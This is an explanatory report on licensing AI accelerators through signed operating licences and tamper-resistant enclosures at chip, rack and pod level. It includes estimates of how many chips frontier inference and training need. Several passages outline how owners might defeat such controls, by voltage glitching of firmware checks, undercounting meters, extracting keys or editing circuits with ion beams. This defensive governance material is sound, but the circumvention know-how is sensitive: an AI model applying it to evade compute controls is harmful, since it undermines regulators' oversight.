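# Chip-Level and Pod-Level Enclosures for Licensing AI Hardware

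## What hardware licences and enclosures are

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Researchers in AI governance have proposed that chip makers could make such hardware run only while it holds a valid licence, or equip it so that its owner can prove to someone else what computations it performed. Both proposals need a physical boundary, called an enclosure, because the person with the strongest reason to bypass the mechanism usually owns the machine and can physically tamper with it. The designs differ mainly in what the enclosure surrounds, which might be one chip, a rack of 72 chips or a whole building.

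Chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because they are physical objects that must be made, shipped and installed, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a mechanism confined to them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

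### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a cryptographically signed permission without which the hardware stops or slows down. The signature rests on a pair of keys. The licensing authority keeps a private key, which alone can produce its signature, and the chip maker stores the matching public key in the device, which is enough to check a signature but not to forge one. In outline the exchange goes like this:

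1. The device generates a fresh random number and sends it out along with its own identity number.
2. The authority decides whether to grant permission. If it does, it writes a short message containing the random number, the device's identity and an allowance (a week of running time, say, or a fixed number of operations) and signs the message with its private key.
3. The device checks the signature against the stored public key, and checks that the random number is the one it has just made.
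4. If both match, the device resets its meter and runs. Once it has used up the allowance it shuts down or drops to a reduced speed until the next licence arrives.

The identity number keeps an owner from using one chip's licence on another. The random number prevents reuse and also hoarding, which is harder to stop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (James Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design in which licences are numbered in sequence and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. This prevents reuse, but an owner could still request a year's worth of licences in advance and keep using them after the authority had stopped issuing more, a weakness the paper calls licence stockpiling. With a fresh random number, the authority cannot sign next month's licence today, because the device has not yet generated next month's number.

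Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a variant in which the hardware must answer a cryptographic challenge with its own private key at each renewal. They also point out that a late renewal request may mean someone is tampering with the machine, and could prompt an inspection. A late request from one chip is weak evidence on its own, though, because AI chips break down fairly often.

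Designers must also decide what the allowance measures. O'Gara and colleagues list options including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moved to memory. Petrie favoured clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, judging them easy to count, comparatively hard to falsify and a fair proxy for the operations that go into training. A device could meter several quantities at once, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

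The exchange does not require an internet connection. Harack and colleagues distinguish online licences, which need a reliable link and allow quick, frequent renewals, from offline ones, which suit a facility with no outside network. A short allowance lets the authority cut off a machine quickly, but it also means more requests and more ways for an innocent operator to be left with idle hardware. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the manufacturer or a regulator signs and supplies the key. Harack and colleagues add that under a treaty the inspected state could run the licensing system itself, provided the other side can see how it works.

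Intel already sells processors with certain functions that customers unlock by buying licences. Such licensing is less advanced for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, rates compute licensing as deployable now for regulatory reporting, but as still needing research and development before hardware can enforce it.

### Licensing, verification and export licences

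Licensing differs from verification in that it prevents use. In verification, the owner makes a claim about what the hardware is or what it did, and another party checks that claim but may have no power to stop the machine. CNAS gives as examples claims about how much computation a training run used and which dataset went into it.

Verification schemes often use two tools, attestations and cryptographic commitments. An attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of some data that lets the owner prove later that the data has not changed. A developer could hand over the fingerprint of a training log on the day of the run and keep the log itself secret. An inspector who later sees the log in a secure facility can recompute the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered the log since that day.

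Verification without licensing leaves a gap, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes for software. A developer can run training code inside a protected area of the processor and obtain a credible record of that run, then run other code on the same chips the next day with no record. Licensing can close the gap if the authority renews a licence only after auditors have received evidence about the previous period.

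An export licence differs from the digital licence that a chip reads. It is a government's permission to ship goods, and it binds the exporter. O'Gara and colleagues state that the digital licence is unrelated to export approval. CNAS proposes linking the two by policy. An exported chip would carry an early form of operating licence tied to the terms of its export approval, and the authority could stop renewing that licence if the chip turned up with a forbidden buyer. These positions are compatible because the two licences are separate, and a government may make one conditional on the other.

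### Why both need a physical boundary

Chip security has mostly protected owners from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues stress that with licensed hardware, the owner may be the attacker, and has both physical access and plenty of time. CNAS similarly notes that makers of existing commercial features did not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack of this kind. Many devices will not start unless their firmware, the low-level code that runs them, carries the manufacturer's signature. An attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage just as the device checks the signature. If the device has no protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the device runs the new firmware without the original's licence requirement. An attacker can also tamper with the meter so that the chip undercounts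 its work and never exhausts its allowance. To defeat verification, an attacker can extract the device's private key and use it to sign false statements in the device's name.

Enclosures are meant to make such attacks visible or useless. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference and immediately erases its keys or disables the hardware. Tamper resistance is a looser term for anything that makes interference slower or more expensive. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough for verification, but guarantees about future use need a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

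A state that wants to stay in a treaty while secretly breaking it has to fear a broken seal, because the seal would expose the cheating. A state that has decided to leave the treaty can open every cabinet openly, since the other side already knows what it is doing. For the licence to bind a state that is leaving, the chips must be inoperable by the time the cabinet is open. It is uncertain how far any enclosure can achieve this against a state. Petrie and Aarne think that national attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

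The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) combines a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors an AI chip and enforces or certifies agreed rules. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect a leading chip, with its tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. But two parties that distrust each other might both be able to examine the much simpler guarantee processor, and they could then treat the AI chip as a black box.

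### The possible boundaries, from smallest to largest

Petrie and Aarne list boundaries from the chip up to the rack and beyond, and Harack and colleagues fill in the upper end:

- A single chip. Tampering with logic inside this boundary would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, but data leaving the chip is exposed and ideally travels encrypted.
- A circuit board carrying an accelerator and its supporting components. A guarantee processor can sit here as a separate part.
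- A server tray, the drawer-like unit that slides into a rack, with several accelerators in it.
- A rack or pod. A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together on one task.
- A shipping container with one or more pods inside. Harack and colleagues suggest this for armed forces: both sides inspect the hardware in a shared facility, the owner then drives the container to a secret location, and sensors keep reporting that nobody has opened it. They call the idea highly speculative.
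- A whole data centre, where the boundary consists of walls, guarded entrances and cameras.

Enclosing a pod instead of a tray also changes which cables cross the boundary. Chips inside a pod exchange data over very fast scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, while a slower scale-out network connects pods or servers to one another. For Nvidia's H100 chip, Petrie and Aarne give about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over the connection towards the wider network. A boundary round the pod keeps the fast links inside, so only the slower traffic has to be monitored, perhaps at a gateway, a machine through which all data entering or leaving must pass.

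The pod Harack and colleagues have in mind is Nvidia's rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs, but other makers use the word for much larger systems. Google's eighth generation of TPUs comes in two versions, TPU 8i for inference and TPU 8t for training. A TPU 8i pod has 1,152 chips, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists TPU 8t as coming soon, with 9,600 chips in one "superpod", about 133 times as many as in Nvidia's rack.

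The leading Chinese system is close behind in chip count. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 AI chips, according to AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026). Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to launch it in China in the fourth quarter of 2026. In the same article, Huawei's rotating chairman presents large groupings of chips as the way around the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing.

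For an enclosure, the floor plan matters more here than the chip count. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes 64 chips to a cabinet, with 128 cabinets for computing and another 32 for communication, on about 1,000 square metres. One Huawei cabinet has roughly as many chips as one Nvidia rack, but the full pod fills a hall. A "pod enclosure" for the Nvidia machine could be a locked cabinet lined with sensors. For the Atlas 950 it would be a room that technicians enter, and securing it would be more like securing a data centre. Arguments about pods that leave out the number of chips can easily confuse these two kinds of enclosure.

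Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that Google's network can connect up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, or about fourteen superpods.

### Where the check is, where the wall is, and what one licence covers

The phrases "chip-level licensing" and "pod-level licensing" each cover three separate design choices: where the hardware checks the licence, where the physical boundary lies, and how many chips one licence covers. A designer can choose the chip level for one and the pod level for another within the same machine.

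A rack of 72 chips could share one licence even if every chip has its own checking circuit. At renewal time, each chip makes its own random number. A controller in the rack sends all 72 numbers to the authority in one request, and the authority signs one message that lists them all. Every chip receives this message, looks for its own number and checks the signature for itself. The maker could still choose to seal each chip in its own package, put the whole rack inside a monitored cabinet, or do both.

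The check could instead sit in a gateway at the edge of the rack. The authority would still sign one licence for 72 chips, but an attacker who opened the cabinet and bypassed the gateway would have 72 working chips. If each chip did its own check, the attacker would still have to bypass 72 separate checks after opening the cabinet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes checks at a still lower level, with thousands of small checking circuits spread through each chip.

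The number of chips each licence covers affects how much record-keeping is needed and how selectively an authority can refuse permission. Google's 134,000-chip network would need 134,000 licences at every renewal if each chip had its own, but only fourteen if each licence covered a 9,600-chip superpod. Producing the signatures takes little computation. Keeping accurate records as chips fail and technicians swap them is harder, and O'Gara and colleagues list licensing across hundreds of thousands of chips among their open problems. However, an authority that issues one indivisible licence per superpod cannot withhold permission from only 500 of the chips in a superpod.

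The choice of enclosure and the choice of where to check the licence constrain each other, because the circuit that checks the licence and the wire from it to whatever it switches off must both lie inside a protected boundary. Sealing each chip separately does not protect a check made in a rack controller outside the seals, whereas sealing the whole rack protects a check made anywhere inside it.

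Harack and colleagues argue that the models most in need of governance will generally require more than one chip, and conclude that pods are the more appropriate enclosure size for licensing. Their argument supports having one licence cover many chips. Justifying a single enclosure around the rack would also require showing what would go wrong if the rack's 72 chips shared a licence but each had its own seal.

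## Why frontier models need many chips

The argument for governing AI hardware by the pod starts from the claim that the models most worth governing need more than one chip. Running a large model takes anywhere from a few chips to a rack, because the model has to fit in the chips' memory. Training one takes far more, because a single rack would need centuries to do the arithmetic.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to base their calculations on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These are reasonable stand-ins as long as they are not far behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved, and put the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. However, models with similar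 scores can differ a lot in size, and the closed ones may well be larger.

### Fitting a model into memory

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Inference means using the trained model to produce answers. For that, all the parameters normally have to be in the chips' fast memory, along with some working memory, so the smallest workable number of chips is:

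minimum chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ usable memory per chip, rounded up

Most of the working memory goes to the key-value cache. It holds intermediate results for the text each user has sent and received, so the chips don't have to recompute them for every new word. The cache grows with the length of conversations and the number of users. Spheron, a GPU rental company, also allows for overhead equal to 5% of the parameters' size.

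Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in autumn 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). The parameters take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each, or 525 GB at half a byte. Sellers often advertise Nvidia's B200 chip with 192 GB of memory, so holding the parameters would take at least six chips at one byte each, or three at half a byte. The benchmark results in Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* list slightly less memory for the B200 and considerably more for the newer B300 and GB300. The table uses Nvidia's figures and leaves out working memory.

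| Chip | Memory | Chips at 1 byte per parameter (1,050 GB) | Chips at half a byte (525 GB) | Chips for Mistral's actual 4-bit file (610 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| GB200 | 186 GB | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| B300 | 270 GB | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| GB300 | 288 GB | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The last column differs from the one before it because a "4-bit" model does not store everything in four bits. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, a parameter can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these, and each small block of parameters shares a multiplier that scales them. Some layers lose too much accuracy in this format, so engineers leave them at 8 or 16 bits. When Nvidia compressed its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, it took up 352 GB, compared with the 275 GB it would have needed at half a byte per parameter. Mistral's file uses about 0.58 bytes per parameter.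 Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run the model, which is the minimum for the B200 and one more than the minimum for the B300.

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as most large open-weight models now are. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. Each token uses only about 52 billion parameters, or 5% of the total. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts, and fetching them from slower storage would slow generation down.

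### Why operators use more than the minimum

A model that only just fits in memory is slow and can serve few people. To produce one token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, which is 52 GB for Large 4 at one byte per parameter. A B200 can read roughly 8,000 GB per second, so one chip doing all the reading could give a single user at most about 150 tokens per second, however fast it calculates. Eight chips that each read an eighth of the parameters could in principle be eight times as fast, less the time they spend exchanging results.

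Extra chips also leave far more memory for serving users. Four GB200s have 744 GB of memory, which leaves 134 GB of working memory for all users once Mistral's 4-bit file is loaded. A rack of 72 could run 18 such copies, with about 2,400 GB of working memory in total. A single copy spread across the whole rack would leave nearly 12,800 GB, over five times as much. In practice the gain is smaller, since operators usually keep some parts of the model on every chip.

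Mixture-of-experts models also benefit from being spread across many chips because each memory read can then serve many users at once. A chip serving only a few users may read an entire expert from memory to process one or two tokens. In a rack serving thousands of users, each chip can hold just a few experts and receive a steady stream of tokens for them.

Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

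- They can split every layer, so that each chip holds a slice of it and computes part of the result. The chips must combine their parts before they go on to the next layer, many times per token, and this works well only over very fast links. The recipe in vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, for a predecessor of Large 4, splits the model this way across eight H200 chips at one byte per parameter. Memory for the parameters alone would require five.
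- They can give each chip a run of whole layers, as on an assembly line. The chips exchange less data, but every token still has to pass through all of them in turn, so an individual user sees no gain in speed.
- They can place different experts on different chips. The chips then send each token to wherever its experts are and collect the results, again at every such layer.
- They can run independent copies of the model, each on its own group of chips with its own users. The groups then have no need to communicate.

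Operators can also use different chips to process a prompt and generate the answer. Chips can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They generate the answer one token at a time, which puts most of the load on memory. Nvidia describes using its Dynamo software to separate the two phases for Mistral Large 3 and match their speeds.

These needs can push the number of chips far above the minimum, as with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its 4-bit file takes up about 1,560 GB, which would fit on six GB300s. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommend at least eight GB300s, and several servers for production traffic. The serving configuration in a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the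 nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 accelerators or more, which is over ten times the minimum and close to a full rack of 72. These are recommended set-ups, and companies that serve models rarely disclose how many chips they use for each copy.

Smaller models gain less from a full rack. Nvidia's benchmark results include DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, on groups of different sizes:

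| Hardware | Total tokens per second | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 58,582 | 7,323 |
| 72 GB200s | 486,141 | 6,752 |
| 8 B300s | 70,326 | 8,791 |
| 288 GB300s (four racks) | 2,494,310 | 8,661 |

Output per chip is about the same in an eight-chip server as in a rack, and if anything slightly higher. The comparison is rough, since the chips differ a little and different companies supplied some of the systems. It also covers only total output, and much of the benefit of a rack is that each user gets an answer faster. Still, an operator processing a large pile of documents overnight with a model of this size could do nearly as well with nine separate servers as with one pod. Such a model needs several chips because of its memory requirements, but not necessarily 72.

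### How many chips training takes

Training needs more memory than inference because the chips have to store more about each parameter. A common method uses 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in the form used for calculation
- 2 for its gradient, which indicates how a small change in the parameter would affect the model's error
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 for two running averages of past gradients, which steady the adjustments

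For a model the size of Large 4, that comes to 16,800 GB. This takes 88 chips at 192 GB per chip, or 91 at the 186 GB that Nvidia lists for the GB200. A rack of 72 GB200s has a little too little memory, but a rack of 72 GB300s has enough, with about 3,900 GB left for intermediate results. Developers can reduce the 16 bytes by storing some of these numbers less precisely. Based on memory alone, one or two pods could train a trillion-parameter model.

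Time makes the number far larger. The research institute Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is a little under half of a B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

1. 5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ per second = 5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
2. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
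3. 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 7.8 million ≈ 64,000 chips.
4. 64,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 900 pods.

A single pod working at the same rate would take about 220 years.

Doubling the sustained speed, or allowing six months for the run, would halve the number to around 450 pods. The calculation can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on H100s, an older and slower chip. That is about 114,000 H100s running for 90 days. Dividing the operations by those hours gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ per second for each H100, so 10¹⁵ is a plausible rate for the next generation. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Even if the result is off by a factor of two in either direction, the run would still need hundreds of pods.

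Larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that pace would bring a run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would require about 4,500 pods on the same assumptions. However, Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI used less computation in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5. A run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models to have passed by the start of 2027, would occupy about 180 pods for 90 days.

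Training even a model some way behind the leaders takes dozens of pods. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs, the equivalent of 53 racks of 72. That is about 40 times the minimum number of chips given by the memory calculation. If the run lasted 90 days at the rate assumed above, it used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventeenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

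Developers can use so many chips at once because most of the work of training can proceed in parallel. One step of a run goes roughly as follows:

1. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its members in the ways described above, and receives its own batch of text.
2. The group predicts the text token by token, compares its predictions with the actual text and computes a gradient for every parameter.
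3. All the groups average their gradients over the network.
4. Every group makes the same adjustment to its copy, and the next step begins.

A large run repeats this process many thousands of times. Many pods share the training, and each pod's own traffic looks much the same whether it works with ten others or a thousand.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to divide up. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so separate pods can do it as long as they send back the finished text and regularly receive the updated parameters. Mistral showed a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Lautier reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work,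 rose from 28% to 41% over that period. A model can therefore gain some of its ability in a stage where much of the work fits inside individual pods.

### One pod for inference, hundreds for training

A rack-sized pod is a natural unit to license for inference on the largest models. A copy of Kimi K3 in Mozilla's configuration fits inside one rack, so an authority that refused to renew the rack's licence would shut down only that copy.

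Refusing to license one pod in a large training run barely slows the run. If an authority cut off ten of the 900 pods in the Grok 4 example, the other 890 would finish the job about a day late. To stop the run, the authority would have to know which pods were working on it together, and it could not learn this from the enclosure around any one pod. A limit on the size of training runs therefore needs some way to add up the work of many enclosures. Petrie and Aarne accept this. In their FlexHEG design, the guarantee systems on different accelerators communicate so that they can apply a rule to a computation that spans them all.

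Larger pods would reduce the number needed, but the authority would still have to know which ones were involved. If Google's TPU 8t chips sustained the same 10¹⁵ operations per second, the example would take about seven of Google's 9,600-chip superpods. The pods also do not have to be in the same place. Harack and colleagues plan for the pessimistic case in which developers can spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency.

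### Models that fit on one chip

Some capable models fit on a single chip, so they need neither a pod nor a server. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis judged OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the best model that fit on a single H100 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It scored below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had come out that April. HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that by April 2026 Artificial Analysis had found two much smaller models, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion, comparable to GPT-5 on its Intelligence Index. GPT-5 had been OpenAI's flagship eight months earlier. At two bytes per parameter, the two small models take up 54 and 62 GB, which fits within the H100's 80 GB. However, the index averages many tests, and small models tend to recall fewer facts than large ones with the same average.

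In Mozilla's report, which uses data up to 1 September 2026, the best open model that fits on one GPU scores 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one server scores 52.6. Tom's Hardware calculates that these scores are 23 and 10 points below that of the best model overall. Limiting an operator to one chip instead of one server therefore lowers the best available open-model score by 12.6 points, which is more than the gap between the server model and the best model overall.

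That gap may already be narrower. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and scores 42 on a later version of the index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The preview of Large 4 scored 38, Kimi K3 44 and the best open-weight model 46, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 in September. Scores from this version are not comparable with Mozilla's. If GLM-5.3-Flash compresses as well as Nemotron 3 Ultra or Large 4 did, a 4-bit version would take up 185 to 205 GB. That is too much for a B200, but a B300 would have at least 65 GB left for working memory. The score of 42 is probably for a less compressed version, and a 4-bit one might score somewhat lower.

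The result matters most for cyberattacks, one of the dangers a licence might be meant to control. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, GLM-5.3-Flash scores 50 and the two leading models each score 56. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score far lower, at 33 and 29, but only because they declined some tasks, so the index does not measure their full ability.

More models will fit on one chip as memory grows, even if compression does not improve. A GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100. The smallest version of Large 4 that Lautier lists is 233 GB, or about 1.8 bits per parameter on average, so a trillion-parameter model can now fit on a single B300. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses when compressed this much.

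Using a single chip still imposes limits. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends two B200s for that model at one byte per parameter. It allows one B200 for the 4-bit version, but only if the operator reduces the amount of text the model can handle at once. One chip also serves fewer users, which is a serious problem for a company with millions of customers but hardly matters to someone who wants one assistant for breaking into computers.

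A licence that applied only to groups of linked chips would not cover running these models. It could still cover training them, because developers generally train small models on large clusters, often using the outputs of bigger models as training data. Once a developer has published the parameters, though, anyone with one unlicensed chip and enough memory can run the model.

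## The case for licensing and sealing each chip

The simplest argument for putting the licensing mechanism in each chip is that everyone who uses an AI chip would then need permission, whether they run a small model on one chip or a large one on a rack. Supporters add that the chip stays protected wherever it goes and whatever its owner connects it to.

CNAS set out a general version of chip licensing in January 2024. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module, a small protected circuit that lets the chip operate only if its firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, the licence is current. Without compulsory updates, an owner could keep old firmware and use a known flaw in it to avoid the licence. CNAS argues that much of this technology is already in commercial use. On-chip mechanisms stop people from installing unauthorised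 apps on iPhones, and Google uses such mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS suggests strengthening these mechanisms against hostile owners in stages, starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident, and finally making them so hard to tamper with that inspections matter less. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still described the licensed chip as a proposal.

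Three more detailed designs, all by James Petrie alone or with colleagues, put the mechanism in the chip's circuits, in its firmware, or in a sealed case around it.

### Thousands of locks inside the chip

Petrie's 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each chip. Each block runs its own licence exchange, with its own random number, and keeps count of how much work it may still allow. It also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right according to the first digit of their address. When its count reaches zero, the block stops performing this task.

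The count starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises by a set amount with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. The chip is therefore off unless somebody keeps authorising it. Petrie chose this design because an authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

Most of a block's transistors go into checking signatures. Compact circuits for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, need about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator may need only 70 more transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add 400 million, or about 0.5% of the chip's area.

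Old licences are useless to an attacker. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed every block's licence twice a day for five years. The authority would have signed about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a block's next 128-bit random number matched the number in any of them would still be about 1 in 10²⁵. The chip also contains no secret worth stealing, since the factory builds only the authority's public key into the wiring.

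Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to find only one way in. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this, since an attacker has to get past most of the blocks without breaking the chip. An attacker could try to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, but most common tools of this kind can't resolve features as small as those on leading chips. Designers can also place the security transistors right next to the ones that do the essential work, so that a slip with the beam would ruin both.

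How much this helps depends on how often an edit goes wrong. If an attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks and each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip, the chance of ending up with a working chip is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. If the risk per edit were 1 in 100,000, the attacker would succeed about 95% of the time. Nobody knows the real risk per edit, because nobody has made a chip with these blocks.

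Having many blocks does not help against a flaw they all share. Someone who stole the authority's private key could unlock every block in every chip, and a future quantum computer might work out the key. A careless layout might also leave a route through the chip with no block on it, and an attacker could then write software that uses only that route. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and mixing several kinds of block in the same chip, including some that use no cryptography.

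A block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority has a copy. The random number selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must give their values. After about 100 licences, more than enough for five years of monthly renewals, up to half of the bits are no longer secret. An attacker then has to guess about 25 bits, which Petrie estimates would take a year at one guess per second. That estimate is probably too high, because some random numbers select mostly bits that are already known. An attacker who can get a new random number for every guess would need only about 1.8 million attempts on average, which would take three to six weeks at one or two seconds each. With 20,000 secret bits, the same attack would take centuries.

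All of this is a design on paper, with no simulation or prototype. The closest thing to a test is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote a related off-switch in the code engineers use to describe circuits before manufacturing, and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit correctly accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, and checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles. However, Forzani's switch turns a chip off when a signed command arrives, so a chip that never receives the command keeps running. The chip also has to store a secret key. The thesis supports Petrie's claim that such circuits can be small, but it provides little evidence about whether they could withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory.

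### Licences through a firmware update

Embedded blocks can only go into new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design meant to work on chips already sold as well. It puts the licence check in the firmware and relies on security hardware the chip already has. At startup, the firmware looks for a valid, unused licence, records it as used and then counts down the clock cycles it allows. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip loses any unused cycles when it powers off.

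Two security features are essential:

- The chip must check the firmware's signature at start-up and refuse older versions. Otherwise the owner could go back to the last version without a licence requirement.
- It needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite, to record its identity and the licences it has used. A chip that cannot store this record could instead ask for fresh authorisation at every start.

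Petrie rates three others as useful. The chip could attest to its firmware version and the licences it has used, compare several meters to detect tampering, and have some protection against physical interference or at least show signs of it.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes a component that checks the firmware before the GPU can start and prevents a return to older versions. Petrie infers that the H100 has the essential features, though the public documents don't state how much secure memory is free. Petrie would prefer to record each licence by blowing a tiny fuse on the chip. Each fuse can be blown only once, and perhaps only tens or hundreds are unused. If a chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the fuses to last five years. The authority would then have to wait up to 18 days of running time for a chip to stop.

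Petrie acknowledges that without additional hardware, this design is vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage has to fool one check instead of thousands. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for smugglers but weak for states. Firmware flaws are a more general problem, because once someone has found one, copying the attack costs almost nothing. An owner can keep using the flaw by never installing the corrected version.

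The design also depends on owners installing the first update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. None of these measures would persuade someone who already has smuggled chips and does not plan to seek approval to buy more.

### One accelerator in each enclosure

The version of FlexHEG in *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) adds a tamper-responsive enclosure around each accelerator, its memory and a separate secure processor, which is an early form of the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, which can read, block or encrypt it. Battery-powered sensors monitor the enclosure for tampering, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine mesh of conductors, which changes if someone cuts the mesh. After a break-in,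 the system could disable the accelerator by setting thousands or millions of one-time switches spread through its circuits.

The secure processor can also enforce more detailed rules than a simple licence requirement. It could require a licence only for computations of a certain size, or let a model leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, so that only approved chips can run it. Each licence can specify the oldest firmware version allowed, which deals with owners who refuse to update.

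Petrie and colleagues chose to enclose single accelerators, although they thought an enclosure around a whole server would probably be faster to design and deploy. They did so because equipping each accelerator is the simplest way to ensure that they all follow the rules. Technicians can also replace a faulty accelerator as they do now, and an attacker who defeats one enclosure gains only one accelerator.

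One drawback of a small enclosure is that the fast links between chips cross its boundary, so the traffic on them needs encryption. At 900 gigabytes per second and about 60 operations per byte, encryption takes 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 3% of an H100's capacity, unless designers add dedicated circuits for it.

Heat also has to get out through the casing. The temperature difference across a solid casing is:

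power × thickness ÷ (chip area × conductivity)

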